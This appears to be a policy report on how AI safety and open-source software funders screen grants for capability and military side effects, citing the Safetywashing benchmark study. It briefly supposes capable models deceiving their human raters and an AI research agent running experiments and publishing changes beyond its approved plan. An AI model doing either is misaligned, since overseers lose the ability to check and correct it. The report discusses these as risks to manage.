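Eligibility under the rule depends on how a project makes systems safer, not on how much capability it adds. The team with the larger recogniser would be ineligible because its safety gain comes from accuracy. But a team that improved safety directly could qualify even if its method also made AI much more capable. The word "primarily" also allows a project to get some of its safety gain from better performance. The word "standard" limits the rule to abilities that researchers already score. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, isn't a standard performance metric, though it could make a badly behaved model more dangerous.

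| Proposed project | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train a larger model because larger models make fewer mistakes | No | The safety comes mainly from standard performance |
| Warn operators when a system meets unfamiliar conditions | Yes | The project improves safety directly |
| Examine a model's inner workings for hidden faults, and learn how to train better models along the way | Yes | The safety doesn't come from the better training |
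| Protect a model against attackers | No | NSF excluded security research separately |

Some people in the field read the rule more broadly than the wording of the call supports. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, an announcement on the safety researchers' discussion site Alignment Forum, describes work with high capability externalities as "explicitly out of scope". But NSF stated that safety may sometimes require methods for "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic".

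The application form didn't help reviewers apply the broader reading either. NSF returned any proposal that lacked separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the validation, but none of these sections had to include an estimate of the work's effect on general capability. A reviewer could reject a proposal that used accuracy as its case for safety, but would have had no figures on side effects.

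ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that 11 projects shared $10.9 million. They included work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Better reinforcement learning methods could also help developers build more capable systems. The NSF rule allows that side effect as long as the safety gain doesn't come mainly from the extra performance.

### What other funders publish

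Only one of four other funders that support AI safety research has a published criterion that clearly covers capability gains. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems and people, scores proposals on impact, feasibility, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness. The risk criterion in its *Assessment Criteria* is a consequence test that covers whether a project might contribute to "development of more dangerous systems" and whether the team manages that risk properly.

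The neglectedness criterion also discourages capability research, though less directly. The Cooperative AI Foundation explains in *Research Grants 2025* (2025) that it is unlikely to fund work aimed at commercially valuable results, because such work can usually find money elsewhere. Companies pay well for research that makes AI more useful, so a project with a large capability gain will often fail this criterion, although one that produces a dangerous capability with no commercial value would still pass.

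The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, has its own version of differential development. It wants abilities that help people and AI systems cooperate to advance faster than those that are also useful for deception or manipulation. The two can be hard to separate. An AI system that understands what others want can negotiate a fair deal or cheat them, and one that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. The charity therefore also supports research on whether it is possible to advance the beneficial abilities faster.

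The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has no comparable criterion for its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Canada's AI Safety Institute, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. The criteria in UK AISI's *How to apply* are relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Applicants must consider "potential risks", but only as part of showing that the research is feasible.

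UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each of the project's backers to score applications by its own criteria, so some may apply stricter tests than the shared list. The fund is closed, and the institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $40 million on a 2025 call for technical safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas and the dangers the funder wants to reduce. Its main page sets no limit on capability gains, and a separate page gives detailed criteria for each area. Some of the areas could plainly raise capability, such as training small language models that are weak when they answer at once but much stronger when they reason at length in ordinary language. The funder hopes that people could then read the models' reasoning.

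The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, spends about $5 million a year on AI safety. Its *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) favours projects that could greatly reduce existential risk from AI within one to three years, but has no criterion for the capability they might add. It funds open-source tools that automate scientific work, including generating hypotheses and designing experiments. Such tools could help people make AI more capable as well as safer. The institute's *Request for Proposals* on systems with many AI agents lists an earlier grant for game environments intended to support "both safety and capabilities research".

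Foresight also excludes projects that merely apply AI in fields such as healthcare and education. Canada exempts these projects from its policy, but Foresight excludes them because it wants to spend its money on safety, not because it considers them dangerous.

| Funder | Capability gains | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Considers whether the work could contribute to more dangerous systems | No ban in its criteria; welcomes work on avoiding severe conflict |
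| UK AISI, Alignment Project | No shared criterion | Accepts a focus on national security and defence |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 safety call | No test on the main page | No test on the main page |
| Foresight Institute | No criterion | No criterion |

None of these funders asks whether a foreign army could use the results. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that applicants may focus on defence or study new threats as well, and that their nationality doesn't matter. AISI's due diligence covers legal registration, finances and fraud. A team could therefore pass all the published checks even if one member held a post at a listed institute, which would make the same project ineligible under Canada's policy.

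The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) invites research on the dangers of large numbers of interacting AI agents. One topic is how groups of agents gain abilities that no single agent has. Researchers need to understand this to prevent harm, but the same knowledge could help someone make groups of agents more capable.

### A general score for capability

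In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from capability. The title is their word for presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. They think grant applications are one cause, because researchers who want safety funding have a reason to describe ordinary AI research as safety work. Unlike a Canadian applicant, who may benefit from denying that a project advances a technology, an applicant to a safety fund may benefit from describing the advance as safety work.

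The method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the single weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

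Ren and colleagues first adjust every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. They then measure the agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are mostly unrelated.

This invented example has five models and two capability benchmarks. Because there are only two benchmarks and their results tend to rise together, the best combination weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2.

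| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 0.0 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 75 | 60 |

Model B is 0.71 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 0.71 above average in mathematics, so its capability score is zero. The capability score captures 85% of the variation in the two benchmarks.

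With five models, the correlation is 1 minus a twentieth of the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking differs from the capability ranking only in that B and C swap places, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, or 90%. For resistance to attack, the sum is 22 and the correlation is −10%. A developer could expect to do better on the truthfulness test just by building a more capable model, but not on the attack test.

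### What the 2024 figures showed

Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A single score captured 70.8% of the variation in results among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which developers haven't yet trained to hold conversations. Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

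| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
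| Resisting automatically generated attacks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked the models' capability. They also tracked the amount of computation used to train the models, so a company could often improve its "safety" results just by training a larger model.

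A field's name was a poor guide to whether its benchmarks tracked general capability. One ethics benchmark tested whether a model recognised the right answer, while another tested how it behaved in a game. Ren and colleagues also found that scores on older tests of resistance to misleading text mostly tracked capability, whereas resistance to newer attacks that try to make a model ignore its safety training did not. The NSF call had excluded research on protecting systems against attackers, which would have been one of the better areas to keep if the aim had been to avoid funding general capability.

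The 40% cutoff shouldn't decide close cases. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 40% measured across 26 independent models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70%. Many of the models came from the same few families, so they weren't fully independent. AdvGLUE++, a test with altered text, had a correlation of 45.8%, and Discrim-Eval had one of 33.2%. These fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, but the data provide little evidence that the true correlations differ.

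The figures are also dated, because the models included Llama-3 and Mixtral, which are now several generations old. One of the safety benchmarks was GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with a correlation of 77.7%. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was scoring 87.7% on its hardest part, compared with 69.7% for human experts, according to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations. When the best models all score close to the maximum, small chance differences can change their ranking, so the correlation has to be recalculated. Ren and colleagues also recommended regular reassessment, though their reason was that developers keep adding new training methods.

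Funders have since paid for more specific measurements. In that 2025 call, Open Philanthropy preferred tests of particular dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to tests of general programming skill. It also wanted research on the gains from better prompts and tools, which a general score for the model alone doesn't measure. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded a 2025–2026 project at Uppsala University to measure AI systems' ability to coerce, because some of the same skills help them cooperate.

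These projects could produce better warnings of dangerous abilities, but people who want to build such an ability can also use a good test of it as a target. Open Philanthropy asked applicants to hold back representative private test sets when publishing benchmarks, so that the questions would not leak into training data and make the results unreliable. Holding them back also makes it harder for developers to train directly on the test.

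### Why a benchmark can't classify a project

The correlations describe how models differ from one another. A grant funds a change to a model or an attempt to understand one, and the effect of that work can be very different from the pattern across models.

A team might train a finished model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, then test it on a truthfulness benchmark that has an 80% correlation with capability across models. The training may have added no general capability, but the benchmark result alone can't show this because the correlation is so high. The team should therefore also test the model's general abilities before and after the training.

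Ren and colleagues give a similar example. The *Brier score* compares a model's stated confidence with whether its answers are right. Across language models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it reflects both how often a model is right and how closely its confidence matches that rate, which is called calibration. A second measure, which captures only calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. But when researchers compare techniques on a single model, the Brier score may isolate calibration quite well.

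A low correlation doesn't clear a project either. A team could develop a new training method to protect models against attack and find that it also halves the cost of training. The project would then have a very large capability externality, even though the attack benchmark would still have a low correlation with capability. A team can also improve its result on the weapons-knowledge benchmark by making the model worse at everything, which adds no capability but achieves little.

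One remedy, proposed by Hendrycks and Mazeika, is to hold the model fixed and measure the effects on both safety and capability. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow this norm, because people have ignored similar ones when a benchmark became popular. They prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability. A funder can require these measurements in the grant agreement, but it has to choose projects before anyone has results, so at that stage it can only compare forecasts or small pilot experiments.

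Dan Hendrycks co-wrote both papers and contributed the idea for the 2024 study, so neither paper independently supports the other.

### Should funders refuse safety work that raises capability?

Training from human feedback is the most disputed case. Developers ask people which of several answers they prefer, then train a model to give more answers like those. Many researchers see this as safety work because it teaches a model to do what people want.

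Hendrycks and Mazeika object that people want clever assistants, so training a model on feedback about how well it summarises documents or writes code makes it better at those tasks. Companies have good reason to pay for that themselves, while safety problems that nobody profits from solving remain short of money. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather see work on honesty, or on teaching models about lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge, than on preferences about everyday tasks. Ren and colleagues add that some of the best base models scored higher than many chat models on MT-Bench, a benchmark meant to measure alignment with human preferences.

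The best reply is that an AI system's abilities are different from its aims. A very capable system that misunderstands what people want could be more dangerous than a weak one, and nobody knows how to write everything people want as a formula. King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold was granted literally, so his food turned to gold too. Feedback lets people correct a system without foreseeing every such mistake. Ren and colleagues also set out this argument, but they call it dubious because it rests on intuition rather than measurement.

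A capability gain can help a safety method spread. Companies are reluctant to adopt a safety feature that makes their product worse, and Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves want researchers to reduce that drawback. No law would be needed for companies to adopt a method that makes a model both safer and more useful. If funders refused every such method, they might end up funding only safety techniques that nobody uses.

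The correlations show that more capable models tend to score higher on common alignment benchmarks, but they don't measure how much capability human feedback adds to a particular model. The same study offers some evidence that making a model conversational can make it less safe in some ways. Chat models were worse than base models at judging their own confidence, and their average error was 11.5% higher. But developers change several things when they turn a base model into a chat model, so human feedback may not be the cause.

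The most important consideration seems to be what would happen without the grant. If a company would do the same work next month, the grant does little harm but also little good, and the funder should spend the money elsewhere. That is a good reason to turn down another project on making assistants more helpful, but not to turn down one that uses human feedback to make models admit uncertainty, if no company is doing that work.

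Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a harder case. Its supporters want to find dangerous behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Open Philanthropy argues in its 2025 safety call that sufficiently capable systems could deceive the people who rate their answers, and human feedback would then stop working. Someone who could examine the model's internal processes might still notice the deception. If so, funders who refuse to support interpretability research because it might raise capability would give up one of the few ways to check a deceptive system.

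The opposing argument is that people who understand a machine can usually improve it. An interpretability researcher who discovers why a model fails at long calculations has told its developer what to fix. Discovering which parts of a network contribute most to its performance could lead to cheaper models. Once researchers publish such findings, the funder can't limit their use to safety teams, and companies have far more staff to exploit them.

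Neither side has good measurements of how much interpretability improves safety or speeds up AI development. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. Open Philanthropy noted in 2025 that interpretability's practical uses had been limited and that methods that look inside a model had rarely outperformed methods that don't. That weakens the claim that interpretability already makes AI much safer, and also the claim that it greatly speeds up AI, because a method with few practical uses presumably gives developers little help.

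Some researchers argue that they must build more capable systems to study the dangers those systems will bring. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of other companies and laboratories are already building them, and that safety researchers can study the results. This is convincing for most academic grants, because a university team can usually rent or download a better model than it could build. It is less convincing when the danger appears only in a kind of system that nobody else is building, because a team might then need to create a small example to study.

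Refusing to fund any project that advances AI capabilities would exclude too much safety research, but ignoring capability gains would let money meant for safety go to ordinary AI research. In interpretability, a funder could reasonably support a search for hidden faults in models even if it might help developers a little, and refuse a project whose main product is a cheaper way to train large models.

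## Screening AI safety and software grants: a worked procedure

Small funders of open-source software have to make decisions like these with few staff and short applications. In August 2026 the Dutch foundation NLnet (2026) announced grants for 60 projects chosen from 599 proposals. Applicants can fill in its form in under an hour, so a long security questionnaire could easily take longer than the proposal.

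The seven questions below illustrate how such a funder could combine the tests from the earlier sections. No funder has adopted them as its rule. How much they can achieve depends a lot on software funders' existing rules.

### What two software funders require

NLnet's main programme is the NGI Zero Commons Fund. The European Commission provides most of its money and the Swiss government adds to it, according to NLnet's *NGI Zero Commons Fund Background information*. The German state's Sovereign Tech Agency runs the Sovereign Tech Fund. OSOR's *Funding open source* (2025), a European Commission case study, reports that this fund had paid more than €24.6 million to over 60 projects by mid-2025.

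The table draws on NLnet's *Frequently Asked (and/or Anticipated) Questions*, the OSOR case study and the 2025 rules in the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund*.

| | NLnet | Sovereign Tech Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Size of grant | €5,000–50,000 at first, up to €500,000 in total | At least €50,000, in practice up to €1 million |
| Type of work | Research and development, including new ideas | Widely used base software, but no prototypes |
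| Licence | Open licence for all results | Open licence for all code and documentation |
| Payment | After each milestone | In stages, as the team completes milestones |
| Question about military use or misuse | None | None |

NLnet scores proposals on technical quality, relevance and value for money. At least two members of an independent committee then check that each selected project is eligible, that its budget is frugal and that there are "no other concerns", according to NLnet's *NGI Zero Core Guide for Applicants*, written for a sister fund. A committee member could raise a security worry as one of these other concerns, but the guide doesn't mention security risks to other people. The German fund's six criteria are how widely other software depends on the technology, its importance to society, its lack of funding, the public interest, the planned work and the team's expertise.

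Applicants to NLnet don't have to reveal their real names until it selects their project. NLnet could therefore run a check like Canada's on ties to foreign institutes only between selecting a project and signing the agreement.

Some of NLnet's new grants openly touch on military use. One pays for a radio that lets people talk up to 3 km apart without base stations. Its description mentions hikers, rescue teams, natural disasters and "military operations". Another funds a team to analyse the encryption of satellite links that armed forces also rely on, and to write a better open version. If the Commission's civil-focus rule for Horizon Europe applies to these small grants, a strict reader might object to the description of the radio. NLnet's background page doesn't mention the rule.

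### Open licences and military users

Both funders require open licences, which can't exclude an army. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves licences, maintains the standard definition of open source. Clause 6 of the definition forbids licences from restricting the use of a program in a particular "field of endeavor", as Meshed Insights' *No To “No Hacking” Clauses* (2017) explains. Another clause forbids discrimination against people or groups. The OSI accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

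Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argues in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that a licence should not restrict what a program is used for. His practical argument is that a developer can enforce a licence only through a state's courts, and a state that wants to use a program for torture will find a legal excuse. He also points out that people disagree about which uses are wrong. If every developer banned the uses they disliked, users would have to check the licences of hundreds of components before starting a task. Stallman isn't a pacifist, and has supported efforts to persuade armies to switch to free software.

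Some developers have tried to restrict harmful uses anyway. Civil Software Licenses, a project that publishes licences against building weapons, argues that a ban on harmful actions takes no freedom from decent people. It prefers a short list of specific prohibited uses to a vague ban on evil, and concedes that its licences probably don't count as open source. An earlier project, GPU, added its own condition to a standard free licence and admitted that this contradicted clause 6. Free Software Magazine's *Can the Terms of the GPL Prevent GNU/Linux being used for War?* notes that the condition never used the word "military", and asks whether it would stop an army from modelling nuclear explosions "peacefully".

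Stallman's practical argument is the stronger one. Meta's ban on military use didn't stop Chinese military researchers from adapting Llama. A ban might still deter a law-abiding arms company, but a team that adopted such a ban would lose its eligibility for either fund.

This is more serious for software than for radios, which a factory has to build one at a time, because a published program costs almost nothing to copy and nobody can recall the copies. An army can download it on the same day as a hospital, so a software funder's influence lies almost entirely in what the team builds and when it publishes.

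### Upkeep and general tools

Software upkeep often turns into improvement. In December 2026 the Sovereign Tech Agency agreed to pay €464,160 for work on FreeBSD, a free operating system. *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise* (Dickison, 2026) describes nine packages of work. One will improve how FreeBSD distributes updates. Another will develop full support for Secure Boot, which checks that nobody has tampered with the software that starts a computer. FreeBSD can't yet do this at all on some hardware.

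This ability is new to FreeBSD users, but other systems already have it. A screener should therefore compare the work with the best public software of any kind, because comparing it with the program's previous version would make every useful update look like an advance.

General tools raise a different difficulty, because nobody can list all their uses. Stallman compares a text editor to a pen, which people can use to write anything, including an order to torture a prisoner. Refusing every tool that could help a criminal would rule out text editors, so a funder can more usefully look for functions that help with a harmful task much more than with ordinary ones. A program that searches stolen password files has such a function, unlike one that searches any text.

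### Seven questions

The applicant answers these in a sentence or two each, and a reviewer checks the answers.

1. Which sensitive technology does the project touch? Canada's list is a convenient reference. If the answer is "none", the applicant goes straight to question 4, because a list can miss things.
2. What is the baseline? The applicant names the best public tool or method on the day of the application.
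3. Does the team aim to improve the technology beyond that baseline?
4. What could someone do after the project that they can't readily do now? The answer includes anything scarce that the team supplies, such as data or the skill of putting parts together.
5. What harm could that foreseeably cause, and who would be likely to cause it?
6. Who will get the results, in what form and when?
7. What change in the work would reopen the decision?

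If the answer to question 3 is "yes", a funder that worries about foreign armies checks the team's ties, and an AI safety funder considers the side effects on general capability. The "yes" doesn't count against the project. The check also continues after a "no", which is the main difference from Canada's policy.

Question 4 comes before question 5 so that reviewers consider only the harm the project would add. If the project adds little, or the harm would be minor, the funder funds it without conditions. If it adds something scarce that could do serious damage, the funder looks for a condition that would reduce the risk, and rejects the grant only if it can't find one.

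As in the life sciences, the funder should screen projects after it has shortlisted them on merit. At 20 minutes each, screening 60 projects takes 20 hours, while screening 599 would take about 200. NLnet's reviewers already spend around three weeks putting questions to shortlisted applicants, so they could include the screening questions in the same messages.

### Six applications

The six applications below are invented. Each team asks for €50,000, has a civilian aim and plans to publish everything under an open licence.

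- Library fix: the team will repair a flaw in a library that thousands of programs use to open pictures. At present, a specially made picture can take over the computer that opens it.
- Interpretability tool: the team will write a program that shows which parts of a downloadable language model are active when it gives a false answer.
- Robust training: the team has an idea for training image recognisers so that glare, dirt or deliberate tampering fools them less often.
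- Cyber test suite: the team will write 200 tasks that measure whether an AI model can break into computers, with a worked solution to each.
- Aerial adaptation: the team will fine-tune a downloaded recogniser to find stranded vehicles in drone photographs of floods.
- Agent framework: the team will write a program that lets several rented models divide up a long job, run code and check one another's work. It won't train any model.

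In the table, "caught" means a test calls for restrictions or a closer look. The threshold column uses the Guild's proposal for lighter treatment up to TRL 3, and the TRLs are rough estimates.

| Application | Advancement test | Purpose test | Threshold test | Consequence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library fix | Exempt | Clear | Caught (TRL 9) | Clear if users get the fix before the details |
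| Interpretability tool | Caught | Clear | Clear (TRL 3) | Clear if it only displays the model's workings |
| Robust training | Caught | Clear | Clear (TRL 3) | Clear |
| Cyber test suite | Caught | Clear | Caught (TRL 4) | Caught |
| Aerial adaptation | Exempt | Clear | Caught (TRL 7) | Caught |
| Agent framework | Depends on whether the combination is routine | Clear | Caught (TRL 6) | Depends on what it adds |

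All six pass the purpose test because every team has an honest civilian aim. The test would begin to distinguish them only if one team had a military customer.

A threshold based on computation would also clear all six. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs €2 an hour to rent. The whole €50,000 then buys 25,000 hours, or about 3.6 × 10²² operations, which is little more than a third of the European Commission's 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models. At those prices, the threshold would never flag a small grant unless the team had free computing from elsewhere.

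The maturity rule catches the library fix only because the library is finished software. It would catch nearly everything the Sovereign Tech Fund supports, since that fund doesn't pay for prototypes. The advancement test exempts the fix because the team is using known methods. A small risk remains, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out the flaw and attack people who haven't updated. The funder should pay for the work and agree with the team on when to publish the details. It should review the project again if the team decides to build a program that finds similar flaws automatically.

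Specialists could learn from the interpretability tool how to build better models, so the advancement test flags it. The foreseeable harm is that someone could use the tool to find the parts of a model that make it refuse dangerous requests, and switch them off. But people who have a downloadable model can already fine-tune it to refuse less, so a tool that only displays the model's workings adds little to that danger. A button that edited the model would add more, because it would save an unskilled user most of the work. The funder can therefore support the tool without the editing button.

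A consequence test is hard to apply to robust training because nobody can point to one particular harm. Yet an army would want a recogniser that camouflage and decoys can't fool, and security agencies are interested in this field. The University of Lethbridge's *NSERC-CSE Research Communities Grants* describes Canadian funding for unclassified research on "robust, secure, and safe AI". The funding requires some of the researchers to also do classified work at CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency.

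The advancement test catches what the consequence test misses, and a funder worried about foreign armies should check the team's ties. That check achieves less under an open licence than in a closed project, because a foreign institute can read the published method anyway. It protects only the team's head start and unpublished know-how. Most small funders should probably pay for this project without conditions.

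**The cyber test suite.** Both tests catch this project, one because a good test suite helps developers make progress, and the other because the worked solutions could teach a model or a person to break into computers. How much the solutions add depends on where the tasks come from. If all 200 reuse old flaws with published attacks, the collection mainly saves time. If the team has discovered some of the flaws itself, the funder should insist that the software's makers repair them before anyone else sees the tasks. The team could then publish its results with a sample of the tasks, and give the full set only to testers it has checked.

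That last step conflicts with the software funders' rules. NLnet requires an open licence for the software "in its entirety", so the team couldn't keep part of the grant-funded work private. But NLnet considers only what a team develops inside the project, so the team could ask NLnet to fund the public part and find someone else to pay for the private tasks.

The aerial adaptation is exempt under the advancement test because fine-tuning a recogniser is routine. The consequence test flags it because a program that finds stranded vehicles from the air can also find other vehicles. The Government of Canada also lists uncrewed vehicles, including the software that analyses their surroundings, but this team doesn't improve those either.

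Question 4 settles most of the disagreement. Anyone can already download labelled aerial photographs of vehicles, so another recogniser gives an army very little. The answer would change if the team had unusual photographs, such as ones of vehicles under trees. The funder could then ask whether the rescuers need to find vehicles, or whether finding flooded buildings and blocked roads would be enough. An army could still retrain the program, but it would have to collect and label its own pictures.

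**The agent framework.** No test gives a firm answer before the work begins. Every component already exists, but the combination could count as an advance under the British tax rule, or it could work no better than a simple script. The funder should therefore ask the team to compare the framework with a simple public script, using the same model for both. Suppose the model completes 40 of 100 office tasks and 10 of 50 hacking tasks with the script. If the framework raises these scores to 46 and 11, the team can publish it. If the hacking score jumps to 25 while the office score barely moves, the funder should find out why before anyone can download the framework.

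### Between yes and no

In these examples, the funder has four options short of refusal. The costs below are for a €50,000 grant. They assume that staff time costs €60 an hour and an outside specialist costs €800 a day. The amounts of time are guesses.

| Condition | Work for the funder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Three hours of discussion with the applicant | €180 |
| Review at a milestone | One specialist day and two staff hours | €920 |
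| Staged release | Half a specialist day and two staff hours for each of two stages | €1,040 |
| Restricted access to results | Two staff hours for each of 30 requests a year | €3,600 a year |

Narrowing the scope is easiest because it happens before the work starts. It also fits how the funders already work. NLnet's reviewers can suggest small changes to a plan, and the Sovereign Tech Agency spends up to eight weeks refining each project with the applicants. Stallman gives similar advice to developers, who have no duty to write features that lend themselves to uses they disapprove of. The drawbacks are that honest users may want the missing feature and that, under an open licence, anyone with the skill can add it later.

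A milestone review costs more but lets the funder wait for evidence. Both funders pay in stages, so they could hold back a payment until the review is finished. For projects above €50,000, NLnet can already make part of the payment depend on an independent security audit. That audit looks for weaknesses in the software, whereas a milestone review would consider what the software lets other people do. A small funder may have the most trouble finding a specialist who understands the project and isn't competing with the team.

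In a staged release, the team gives the results to a few people first and to everyone later. For the library fix, the first group would be the developers of large programs that depend on the library, who need a few days to update. For the agent framework, it might be a group of testers. The funder should hold the last payment until the final stage, since it has little influence over a team that has already received all its money. Staging makes most users wait, and a funder that holds back a security fix for too long leaves them exposed to attackers who find the flaw themselves.

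Restricted access is the most expensive of the four because someone has to keep handling requests after the grant ends. Three years of this would cost €10,800, more than a fifth of the grant. Restricted access is also the only one that an open licence rules out, because everyone who receives open-source code may pass it on. A small funder should use it rarely, and preferably have an institution that already checks its users handle the requests.

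The procedure needn't cost much. Suppose a funder makes 60 such grants, worth €3 million, and spends 20 hours on the seven questions. If six projects need a milestone review and one needs restricted access for three years, the total is about €17,500, or 0.6% of the grant money. Under Canada's approach, most of that effort would go into checking people, and the funder would learn little from those checks about results that everyone can download.

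### When an AI agent makes the advance

This procedure assumes that a team knows roughly what it will do, which is less safe to assume when an AI agent does part of the research. Suppose the aerial adaptation team tells an agent to reduce the number of vehicles its recogniser misses. Over a weekend, the agent runs 300 experiments and finds a change to the training that makes the recogniser better at finding small objects of every kind. The project began as a use of existing computer vision, but it has produced the kind of method that a funder would have wanted to screen.

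Agents are more likely than people to make a lucky discovery because they make many more attempts. If each experiment has an independent 0.5% chance of producing a general improvement, a student who runs ten has about a 5% chance of finding one, while an agent that runs 300 has about a 78% chance. An applicant who plans to use agents like this can hardly answer question 3 with a simple "no", even if nobody on the team cares about computer vision.

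The team may not notice the advance, either. It sees that the recogniser misses fewer vehicles, as it asked, and has little reason to find out why. Canada's requirement to report an unplanned advance doesn't help if nobody notices it. A simple check would be to test the change on a public set of unrelated photographs. If the recogniser improves there too, the agent has probably found a general method, and the team should tell the funder.

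By then the method may already be public. Many open-source teams work in public, and an agent with permission to update the project's code can publish a discovery before anyone has read it. For projects with a serious answer to question 5, the funder could require the agent to work in a private copy until a person approves each change. The agent also needs a limit on how many experiments it can run before someone looks at the results, because it won't check whether it has left the approved plan unless the team tells it to.

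NLnet has the beginnings of such a system. In *Apply for a grant*, it says it wants proposals and projects "made by humans, not AI". NLnet (2025) adopted a policy in December 2025, and revised it a month later, that allows teams to use generative AI but requires them to disclose any substantial use. They should mark generated code, name the model and provide the prompts and the output, or a summary. NLnet's aims are honesty, quality and clean copyright, but the same records would help a reviewer work out when a project changed course and whether a person had asked for the change.

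The records track the code that the team keeps, so they may leave out hundreds of failed experiments that would show a specialist what the agent was looking for. The policy also covers only generative AI. The team has to disclose when a language model writes the experiments, but it could make the same discovery with an older kind of automatic search without keeping any log.

NLnet's policy lets teams work on generative AI itself only if the approved plan includes it. If a team's agent unexpectedly starts to improve language models, the team has left the scope of its grant, and NLnet has a reason to reconsider its decision. NLnet also won't pay for results that are purely the work of AI. This protects its budget, but it could discourage a team from reporting that an agent made a discovery by itself. A funder that wants to hear about such discoveries should promise that teams who report them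 will still be paid for their own work.

Agents also change the answer to question 4. If anyone can rent the same agent, give it the same public photographs and get the same improvement in a weekend, restricting the discovery would achieve little, even though it is new. The funder should worry more when the agent relied on something others lack, such as private data or a large amount of computing power. The funder can check this by asking the team to repeat the search using only public materials, which may cost less than a day of a specialist's time.
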